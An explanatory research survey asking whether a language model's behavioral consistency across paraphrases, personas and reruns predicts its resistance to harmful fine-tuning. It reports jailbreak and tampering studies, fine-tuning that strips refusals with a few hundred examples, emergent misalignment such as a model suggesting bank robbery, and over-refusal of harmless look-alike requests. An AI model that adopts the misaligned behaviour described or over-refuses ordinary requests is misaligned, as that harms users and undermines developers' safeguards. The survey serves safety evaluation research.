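# Behavioral consistency of language models as a predictor of robustness to harmful fine-tuning

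## What does it mean to say that consistent models resist harmful fine-tuning?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model on data that makes it comply with harmful requests or give harmful answers. Behavioral consistency is how little the model's behavior changes, before this training, when a request stays the same but its wording, the assigned persona or the surrounding context changes. For example, one model may refuse a dangerous request when a user asks directly but answer it when the user presents it as part of a story, while another refuses both times. The claim is that more consistent models are harder to make harmful through fine-tuning. Researchers have measured consistency and resistance to harmful fine-tuning separately, but no published study appears to have correlated consistency scores with how much fine-tuning an attack requires across a range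 of models. The existing evidence is indirect, and how strongly it supports the claim depends on how the claim is interpreted.

### How a model gains and loses safety behavior

A language model computes its output from a prompt using billions of numbers called weights, which developers set in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers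 instead of refusing.

Fine-tuning means training a language model further, generally on a much smaller dataset, e.g. to adapt it to legal drafting or a company's support desk. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a shared dimension (the "rank") of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent of that. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) credits methods like LoRA with making adaptation more accessible.

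They also made removing safety behavior more accessible. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith applied a form of LoRA to several open chat models that had refused every unsafe instruction. Afterwards the models refused about 1 percent of them. Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on everyday instruction data with no safety-related questions, and in every case the models then fulfilled more unsafe requests. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), safety that the researchers had instilled by fine-tuning was also lost after further fine-tuning on benign data alone. This is a related but separate problem, since a model could stay safe after benign training and still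 become unsafe after a deliberate attack.

A persona is a character, with its traits and values, that a model can express. Pretraining text contains the voices of many people, fictional characters and machines. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to simulate them, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) adds that a persona requires stable values but not identical behavior in every situation. A model is therefore inconsistent in the relevant sense if it refuses a harmful request under one assigned persona and grants it under another, but not if it only writes formally to a lawyer and casually to a teenager. One reason to expect consistent models to resist harmful fine-tuning is that a single, stable character might hold under both new prompts and new training.

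### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

A model's behavior is a function f(x, θ) of the prompt x and the weights θ. A consistency test varies x and holds θ fixed, whereas a fine-tuning attack changes θ, and the tester then checks the answers to the same prompts. Because f can change little with x but sharply with θ, robustness to changes in the prompt does not entail robustness to fine-tuning. Whether the two occur together in real models is an empirical question.

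A prompt changes a model's behavior only while it is in the context, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later user. Both can produce the same behavior, which makes it tempting to infer resistance to fine-tuning from consistency across prompts. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets past a model's refusal training, often by framing a harmful request as roleplay or a hypothetical. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) classes this as a "failure of invariance", because the output changes with the framing even though the intent stays the same. Context can also change a model's persona. The experiments in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) build on the finding that a series of biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler, each innocuous on its own, can lead a model to adopt that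 figure's persona and misaligned behavior. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports broadly misaligned answers from context alone, though only in susceptible models and mainly when the prompt presents earlier harmful answers as a pattern to continue.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the inference. Che and colleagues studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, that researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the prompt and six on the weights or internal activations. Versions that were vulnerable to prompt attacks also tended to be vulnerable to pruning (deleting weights), perturbed activations and fine-tuning on harmless text. Adversarial fine-tuning, which matters most here, did not group with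 the other attacks in an analysis of which attacks succeed on the same models.

Tampering restored much more of the accuracy lost to one unlearning method, representation rerouting, than prompting did. The original model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and the treated model 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the treated model's score to 28 percent, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. On 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. A model that fails under prompt attacks is therefore likely to fail under fine-tuning, but one that withstands them may still fail under fine-tuning.

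Che and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine off-the-shelf models, eight of them tuned to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks. They attribute this to the small sample. The claim about consistency applies more closely to refusal-tuned models, so this result is the more relevant one, but it is also the weakest statistically. Even a strong correlation would not have settled the question, because a prompt attack searches for the worst input it can find, while a consistency score measures how behavior varies across ordinary changes in wording and context.

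### Losing refusal and becoming misaligned

Fine-tuning can damage a model in two ways. Loss of refusal means that the model answers harmful requests it used to decline. Emergent misalignment means that a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task starts to behave harmfully in a broad range of situations, sometimes in response to harmless requests. For example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ideas to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

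The effect is large and occurs in models from more than one developer. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers in more than 95 percent of test completions before training on wrong advice. After training, it had a more than 40 percent chance of giving a misaligned answer. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four model families on insecure code, using full-weight fine-tuning for two and LoRA for the other two. Alignment scores fell in all four, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100.

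*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls emergent misalignment a "distinct alignment failure", separate from compliance with harmful requests. Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. They tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query without refusing. It scored 7 percent on their misalignment test because of a few narrow areas, but showed no general misalignment. A model can therefore lack refusal without being malicious. Training on wrong advice then made the helpful-only version about as misaligned as the safety-trained one, so safety training had given no noticeable protection. However, the two failures are not fully independent. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for wrong answers instead of supplying them, helpful-only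 versions of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones.

A model can also stop refusing without losing all its safety-related knowledge. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced a model's ability to produce harmful answers by deleting at most about 0.001 percent of its weights, but the model could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. This separation between producing harm and recognizing it fits the observation in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* that a model may retain information about harmfulness after it stops acting on it.

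A score that predicts how fast fine-tuning removes refusals might therefore not predict how training on wrong advice changes a model's character, so each kind of damage might need its own score. Minder and colleagues inserted first-person reflections on values into pretraining documents. Adding them only near the end of pretraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, but models made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas only when the reflections were there from the start. If refusing under pressure and holding stable values have different origins in training, a test of refusals and a test of moral choices could rank the same models differently.

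### Three versions of the claim

Every version of the claim that consistent models resist harmful fine-tuning must be limited to models that start out refusing most harmful requests or, where the damage in question is emergent misalignment, start out aligned. A model that grants every harmful request, however it is worded, is perfectly consistent, but it has no refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

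The correlational version of the claim is that, among such models, the more consistent ones tend to require more examples, training steps or compute to push harmful behavior past a fixed threshold, whatever the reason. One consistent model that breaks easily would not refute this, but finding no positive relation between consistency and resistance across a large and varied set of models would, if the measurements were precise enough to detect one. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data and obtained harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82 depending only on the random seed, so a study that attacks each model once could miss a real relation or report a spurious one.

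The causal version is that making a model more consistent makes it more resistant. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain one, can be used to test this. In *On-Policy Consistency Training*, for instance, the model learns to give a jailbroken request the refusal it would give the direct one. The test is to train one copy of a model this way, give a second copy an equal amount of ordinary refusal training, leave a third unchanged, and run the same attack on all three. The second copy is needed because learning to refuse jailbreaks is also practice in refusing, which might increase resistance by itself. If consistency training makes the model more consistent but no more resistant to the attack, the causal version is false for that method of training. The correlational version could still be true, e.g. because developers who invest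 heavily in safety training produce models that are both consistent and resistant, without one property causing the other.

The predictive version, which has the most direct practical use, holds that a consistency score improves a forecast of how much effort an attack takes, beyond what refusal rate, model size and model family already provide. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) offers one candidate score, the State Sensitivity Indicator, which is higher when a model's robustness to jailbreaks stays stable across operating conditions. A researcher could test the predictive version by fitting one forecast with the score and one without it, then comparing their errors on models not used to fit either. Equal errors would refute it even if consistency and attack effort were strongly correlated, because the score might only duplicate information already in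 the refusal rate.

Published results show why a model's starting point needs to be separated from its susceptibility. *TamperBench* (2026), a comparison of 21 models under many kinds of tampering, found that post-trained models in the Qwen3 family were generally less harmful after an attack than their base counterparts. But the base models were already less safe before the attack, so their higher harmfulness scores afterward do not show that tampering affected them more. A good starting point also does not guarantee resistance. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that pretraining had made much less misaligned than others still became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning and were not meaningfully more resistant to it.

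### Why a developer would want a cheap forecast

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others. One capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for people who could not have removed them themselves. A company that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service can still monitor users and cut them off, but Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through such services can also override the model's guardrails.

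Developers can test a model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning directly by attacking it themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using coding challenges. The results contributed to the decision to release it. Such attacks require specialist data, computing power and staff, and they may need repeating. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected components after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture or mode of release. A consistency test needs only prompts and a way to grade the answers, so a developer could run it on every intermediate version of a model and reserve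 the attacks for versions that look weak or are close to release.

The forecast could also help a developer choose what kind of access to give. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in steps, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through an online interface, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. A developer that saw signs of fragility at the first step would still have time to retrain the model or hold back the weights. False reassurance is much worse than a false alarm, because it can put a breakable model permanently into circulation rather than just cause a delay or an unnecessary attack run. Tse and colleagues warn that even direct tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, which is a reason to use a consistency score to decide what to attack first, rather than to conclude that an attack is unnecessary.

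## How is behavioral consistency measured?

Researchers measure behavioral consistency by how often a model switches between refusing and answering when they paraphrase a prompt, change the persona, or rerun the prompt unchanged. A model can be consistent by one of these measures and inconsistent by another.

### Agreement across paraphrases

The simplest score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same decision. If a tester writes k wordings of a request and the model refuses a of them, this share is

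[a(a − 1) + (k − a)(k − a − 1)] / [k(k − 1)].

If a model refuses eight of ten wordings of a request and complies with the other two, 58 of the 90 ordered pairs of responses match, so agreement is 64 percent. The model's score is its average agreement over many requests.

Some studies compare only the total number of refusals, which is a weaker test. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models received prompts that began with a claim of legal authority, such as being a lawyer. Rewording the lawyer prefix barely changed a Llama model's refusals (11 versus 12 out of 200) but raised those of another model, Apertus, from 34 to 57. Apertus is clearly sensitive to wording. Llama looks stable, but its two totals could involve different requests, which only a request-by-request comparison would rule out.

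It can also be unclear whether two prompts are paraphrases. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked a model to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services. The model never refused when asked for a list, but it refused 64 to 84 percent of the time when asked for advice about doctors or nursing homes, or which ones to trust. This may be inconsistency or a sensible distinction between listing providers and vouching for them. A tester should therefore decide which prompts ask for the same thing before seeing the results.

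### Repeatability over repeated sampling

A language model generates text by sampling each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A difference between the responses to two paraphrases is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same paraphrase.

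In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this run-to-run variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random choices). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of the 20 replies that carry the most common label, so a request with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 full answers scores 0.70. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests had replies with different labels. This range was 5 to 12 percent with the temperature fixed at 0 and 13 to 24 percent at 1.0.

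Some of this variation came from the grading. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, but the judge still labeled 9 of these sets inconsistently. The grading scale also affected the results. With three labels, the average share of requests with changing labels was 24.9 percent. It fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals and to 17.8 percent when he counted them as full answers. Scores also varied by topic, with requests about copyrighted text averaging 0.568 on the index and those about self-harm averaging 0.990. Two correctly run studies could therefore give the same model quite different scores.

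In Larsen's results, the most stable model was the least safe by refusal rate. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average stability index, 0.965, but refused only 78.5 percent of requests, the fewest of the four models. Qwen3 8B had a lower index, 0.938, and refused 92.5 percent. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship between stability and safety, but the results show that a stability score cannot replace a refusal rate.

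The number of runs a test needs depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of five replies for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature 0, compared with 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0. Adding requests can help more than adding runs. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured how a previously refused request changes a model's willingness to answer a smaller one. For Anthropic's Opus 5, increasing the runs per question from one to ten, with 60 questions, narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 60, with ten runs each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

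Models that write out their reasoning before answering have another source of variation, because a new chain of reasoning can lead to a different decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled five chains of reasoning per prompt and five replies from each chain. It classed a prompt as consistently refused if at least 80 percent of the 25 replies scored below 0.2 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and as consistently answered if at least 80 percent scored above 0.8. It discarded all other prompts, which suited its aim of contrasting clear refusals with clear compliance. A study of consistency would have to keep those prompts, because they account for most of the inconsistency.

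### Stability across personas

Costa and Vicente use two scores that separate the effect of a persona from random variation. A model plays 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, and rates its agreement from 0 to 5 with 30 statements from a moral values questionnaire. Each persona rates each statement ten times at temperature 0.1, for 30,000 ratings per model. For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the mean of the ten ratings and σ(p,q) their standard deviation.

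Susceptibility, S, measures how far apart the personas are. For each question, the researchers take the standard deviation of μ(p,q) across personas, and S is the average of these values over all questions:

S = mean over q of [standard deviation over p of μ(p,q)].

Robustness, R, measures how repeatable the answers are within a persona:

R = 1 / [mean over all p and q of σ(p,q)].

R is 10 when repeated ratings have an average standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 2.5 when the average is 0.4 points. R has no upper limit, because a model that always repeats its ratings exactly has an average standard deviation of zero. Both scores depend on temperature, so they are comparable only between models tested at the same temperature.

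A low S on a questionnaire may only mean that a model is bad at role-play, since different characters should hold different opinions. A tester could measure the consistency of refusals with the same formulas by replacing each rating with 1 for a refusal or 0 for an answer. S would then measure how much the chance of refusal depends on the persona. Costa and Vicente apply the scores only to questionnaires, where they find that S rises and R falls after fine-tuning on harmful data.

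Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured refusals across personas, but on harmless tasks. They gave 16 open models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and varied the prompt by crossing three phrasings with three answer formats. For each text, they tested ten random combinations of persona and prompt rather than all of them. Qwen1.5-32B never refused to rate how offensive a text was when it had no persona, but it refused 17 percent of the time with one. Llama-2-13B refused 87 percent of the time with a persona and about 75 percent without. Several newer models almost never refused in either condition. The researchers conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, but the trend may partly reflect lower refusal rates, because rates that are all near zero cannot differ much between personas.

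### The State Sensitivity Indicator

The State Sensitivity Indicator (SSI), from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, condenses variation across system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) into one number. The researchers tested seven open models against three published jailbreak methods (PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN), which automatically search for prompts that work. They created attack prompts for 50 harmful requests with each model in its default state, then tested the same prompts on that model in the default state and under five personas. Each persona was a system prompt describing someone high in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. The temperature was 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each attack had succeeded. For 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one persona raised the attack success rate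 (ASR) above its default level.

With ASR on a scale from 0 to 1, the score for one model under one attack is

SSI = 1 − 2 × (population standard deviation of ASR across the six states).

The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, which occurs when half are 0 and half are 1. Multiplying by 2 therefore makes the score run from 0 for the least stable model possible to 1 for a perfectly stable one.

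Under the LAA attack, Llama-2-7B had ASRs of 2, 14, 58, 16, 10 and 44 percent. Their mean is 24, and the deviations from it are −22, −10, 34, −8, −14 and 20. The squared deviations add up to 2,400, so the variance is 2,400 / 6 = 400 and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, or 0.20. The SSI is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.600.

The table gives the SSI of all seven models under LAA. The means, standard deviations and lowest possible scores follow from the published ASRs.

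| Model | ASR range across states | Mean ASR | Standard deviation (points) | SSI | Lowest possible SSI at this mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2–58% | 24% | 20.0 | 0.600 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38–90% | 70% | 18.9 | 0.621 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6–38% | 19% | 9.9 | 0.802 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72–88% | 79% | 6.0 | 0.881 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 92–100% | 97% | 2.5 | 0.950 | 0.66 |
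| Qwen2.5-7B | 90–96% | 93% | 2.2 | 0.956 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-7B | 94–98% | 96% | 1.2 | 0.977 | 0.61 |

The three highest scores belong to models that answered at least 90 percent of the attacked requests in every state. Vicuna-7B is the most consistent model in the table, but it is unsafe in every state. Llama-2-7B has the lowest score, yet its average ASR is much lower than Vicuna's. Someone comparing these two models by SSI alone would wrongly choose Vicuna as the safer one.

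A model's SSI also depends on the attack and the system prompts used to measure it. Llama-2-7B scored 0.600 under LAA but 0.945 under PAIR and 0.980 under AutoDAN. The researchers also tested the two Llama-2 models with 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "Philosophy Tutor" and "Data Analyst". Applying the SSI formula to the ASRs under these prompts and the default gives about 0.50 for the 7B model and 0.68 for the 13B model. Both scores are lower than with the five personality prompts, but the 13B model is still more stable. As temperature rose, the states became more alike under LAA and less alike under AutoDAN.

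To check whether the results depended on the exact wording of the personas, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the five descriptions and kept ten paraphrases of each. The personas' average ASRs followed the same order as with the original prompts, from openness (highest) to agreeableness (lowest), and the trait described in the prompt explained about 74 percent of the variance in ASR. However, all five averages were 6 to 17 points higher than the ASR for the original wording, so the original prompts understated the model's vulnerability under these personas. Using the averages would lower the model's SSI from 0.802 to about 0.77. The check covers only Llama-2-13B under LAA, and the paraphrases stay close to the originals because GPT-4o was told to use synonyms and keep the sentence structure. The result may not hold for looser rewording or for other models.

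### Ceiling and floor effects

The last column of the table shows how much the SSI depends on the average ASR. Every ASR x lies between 0 and 1, so x² is never larger than x. If the ASRs have mean p, their variance is the mean of x² minus p², which cannot exceed p − p², or p(1 − p). The standard deviation therefore cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)). At a mean of 50 percent this limit is 0.5, and the SSI can take any value from 0 to 1. At Vicuna's mean of 96 percent the limit is 0.196, so its SSI could not have fallen below 0.61, which is more than Llama-2-7B scored. With only six states, the lowest possible SSI at that mean rises to 0.82, which occurs when five states are at 100 percent and one is at 76.

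A model that answers no requests also gets a perfect consistency score. Llama-3-8B answered none of the requests under AutoDAN in any state, and its SSI was 1.000. Without a jailbreak, all seven models refused every harmful request in every state, so all seven would have scored 1.000. A consistency test that uses only plain harmful requests may therefore be unable to rank models. This problem extends to newer models and to harmless requests. Jordan put 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, to six commercial models, then repeated each refused prompt four times, except those in the most harmful category. Only 9 to 144 prompts per model drew both refusals and other replies.

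Dividing the standard deviation by its maximum, √(p(1 − p)), removes part of the dependence on the average, p. The result is 0.47 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for Vicuna, so Vicuna is still much steadier. But when the average is near 0 or 100 percent, a single reply can change the ratio a lot, and at exactly 0 or 100 percent the ratio is undefined. Comparisons are more reliable when the models have similar averages and the requests are ones that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. For example, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had default ASRs of 88 and 90 percent and both had room to vary, so the gap between their scores (0.881 and 0.621) probably reflects a real difference in stability.

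Percentage agreement has the same weakness. Two graders who both mark nearly every reply as a refusal will agree most of the time, even if they never agree on which replies are the exceptions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one part of Jordan's experiment, two judges agreed on 86.1 percent of 36 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but their kappa was only 0.21. Testers could apply the same correction to a model's decisions on two paraphrases.

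### Sampling noise

With 50 requests, each reply accounts for 2 percentage points of an ASR. If the requests are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of an ASR is √(p(1 − p)/50), or about 6 points at an ASR of 24 percent and 7 points at 50 percent. If a model had a true ASR of 24 percent in all six states and was tested on a fresh sample of 50 requests in each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between states, and the model would score about 0.89 instead of 1.

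The noise was probably smaller, because the researchers used the same 50 requests in every state. If those requests were unusually easy to jailbreak, all six ASRs would rise together and the differences between them would change less. Llama-2-7B's low score is also so far below 0.89 that chance is an unlikely explanation. It hardly changed when the researchers used 520 requests, including the original 50, and the ASRs from that larger set give an SSI of about 0.59. But the difference between Qwen2.5-7B (0.956) and Vicuna (0.977) is too small to rank them by, because it reflects a difference in standard deviation of about one percentage point, which is less than the effect of a single reply on one ASR.

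Changing the set of requests can change the consistency score far more than chance would. On two other collections of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, Llama-2-7B answered none of the requests in any state and scored 1.000. The researchers used a simpler judge for these tests, one that looks for refusal phrases. This does not explain the difference, because with the same judge the model's ASRs on the original requests still ranged from 2 to 56 percent. So a score from one collection is weak evidence of a model's general consistency.

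### Fixed refusals and over-refusal

A model can also score well by refusing automatically. If it has learned to refuse any prompt containing a word like "bomb", it will refuse every paraphrase that keeps the word, under any persona and on every run, without judging what the user wants. Larsen found that replies to prompts with obviously harmful keywords were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18), which could reflect either automatic refusal or correct recognition of clear cases.

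Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show that two models can behave alike on harmful requests but differ sharply on others. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the same harmful requests. One copy learned to give a stock apology followed by reasons, and the other learned to give only the reasons. Both answered 2 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon, the copy trained with apologies answered 39 percent in one collection and 41 percent in another, compared with 71 and 60 percent for the copy trained on reasons alone. The reasons-only copy was slightly less safe on another set of harmful requests, answering 6 percent instead of 2. Testing on AdvBench alone would not have revealed that the copy trained with apologies relied much more on surface wording.

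Pairing each harmful request with a harmless look-alike helps expose this problem. A strict score would count a pair as consistent only if the model refuses every wording of the harmful request and answers every wording of the harmless one, so a model that refuses everything would score 0. The harmless requests have to be difficult, however, because Jordan found that current models already answer nearly everything in the older collections.

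The grading method can also favor stock refusals. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognizes a fixed apology every time but may count a refusal worded differently as an answer. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness*, such a judge agreed with human experts on 62 percent of replies, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4. A model that explains its refusals differently each time could therefore appear inconsistent only because the judge misses some of them.

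Some providers of commercial models run a separate classifier that blocks a request before the model can answer. Jordan records these blocks separately from refusals that the model wrote. A tester who combines them may attribute the classifier's consistency to the model, even though fine-tuning the model would not change the classifier.

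## How is resistance to harmful fine-tuning measured?

Researchers measure resistance to harmful fine-tuning in two ways. They can run the same attack on every model and compare how harmful the models are afterwards, or they can measure how many examples, how many training steps or how much compute it takes to push each model's harmful behavior past a fixed threshold. *TamperBench* compares 21 models by how harmful they are after an attack. Its attacks made nearly every model very harmful, which leaves little difference between models for a consistency score to predict.

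### Attack cost

Suppose one model passes the threshold after 40 training steps and another after 400, but both are equally harmful after 1,000. A test at 1,000 steps would give them the same score, although the second model took ten times as much training to pass the threshold.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, give a formal account of this difference, which the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a reference framework for evaluating defenses. Let f(t) be a model's harmfulness after t training steps, and φ the highest harmfulness the defender accepts. A model has strong resistance if f(t) stays at or below φ however long the attack lasts. It has weak resistance if f(t) does pass φ, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford. The attack cost in steps is

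C = the smallest t for which f(t) > φ.

The definition uses the first crossing because harmfulness may not rise steadily. Fraser and colleagues note that one earlier study found a small decrease in harmfulness between one and five passes through the training data, while another found a general increase.

The choice of threshold affects the comparison. Rosati and colleagues suggest using the safety-trained model's harmfulness before the attack as the threshold. This works for judging a defense, but when different models are compared, it gives the less safe ones a more lenient threshold. A common threshold avoids that problem, but some models may already be above it. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 out of 1 for harmfulness in *TamperBench* before any attack, so it would need no attack to reach a threshold of 0.5.

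Comparisons of how much training two attacks need also depend on the unit. Each training step processes a batch of examples, so an attack with 1,000 steps and batches of 4 takes more steps than one with 100 steps and batches of 64, but processes fewer examples (4,000 rather than 6,400, counting repeats). Compute also grows with the size of the model. If a large and a small model both break after 100 steps, the attack on the large one takes more compute only because each step does.

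### Upper and lower bounds

If a model has not passed the threshold after the maximum of T steps, the tester knows only that C, the number of steps needed to pass it, is greater than T. Statisticians call such a value censored. Recording C as T would understate the model's resistance, and leaving the model out would exclude the most resistant models. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include censored values as lower bounds.

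In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, the most fine-tuning tested. They resisted because they lacked the knowledge, not because they refused to share it, and they still failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt.

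If a model breaks under the smallest attack tried, the test gives only an upper bound on the attack size needed to break it. Even a precise measurement of that size applies only to the attacks in the study, because a better attack might succeed sooner. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense.

### Why the attacked model must stay capable

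Fine-tuning can make a model willing to answer harmful requests but too damaged to answer them well. When *TamperBench* selected for harmfulness alone, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, down from 59 percent. Because such a model would be of little use to an attacker, *TamperBench* counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score. A study of how many fine-tuning steps an attack needs could use the same rule and record the first step at which the model is both harmful enough and capable enough.

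This limit compares the attacked model with the defended one, so it does not measure damage that the defense did before the attack. Rosati and colleagues cover that damage with a separate stability condition, which requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. They also require a defense to work against harmful data its developers did not use. An optional condition is that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

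Counting refusals alone can also overstate the harm. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, two fine-tuned models received the same request for hate speech, and an automatic judge marked both replies as fulfilling it, although one was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

### Early findings

The first studies showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples or fewer could remove most of a model's safety behavior. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Between 10 and 100 examples also removed most of the safety behavior of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, subverted eight models from five organizations with 100 examples and at most one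 hour on a single graphics processor. The attacked models answered harmful questions in categories absent from the training data and still responded normally to ordinary queries. Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, removed GPT-4's protections with 340 examples, with a success rate of up to 95 percent and little loss of usefulness.

Each of these counts is an upper bound on the number of examples needed under that study's conditions, because none of the studies was designed to find the smallest attack that works. The studies also used different data and different tests of success, so the counts do not show that GPT-4 was 34 times as resistant as GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight models in *Shadow Alignment* lost their safety behavior with 100 examples, so that result cannot be used to rank them either.

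### TamperBench

The 21 models in *TamperBench* have up to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers trained to withstand attacks. Of the nine attacks, six are kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two fine-tune the model on harmless text, and one leaves the model's weights unchanged but alters its internal representation of the prompt. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, *TamperBench* ran 40 trials with different settings, discarded any that exceeded the 10 percent limit on lost capability, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

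The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, with worst cases of 0.86 to 0.90.

The most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak. Its average score across all models was 0.84, only slightly higher than ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82 when it updated every weight and 0.81 with LoRA.

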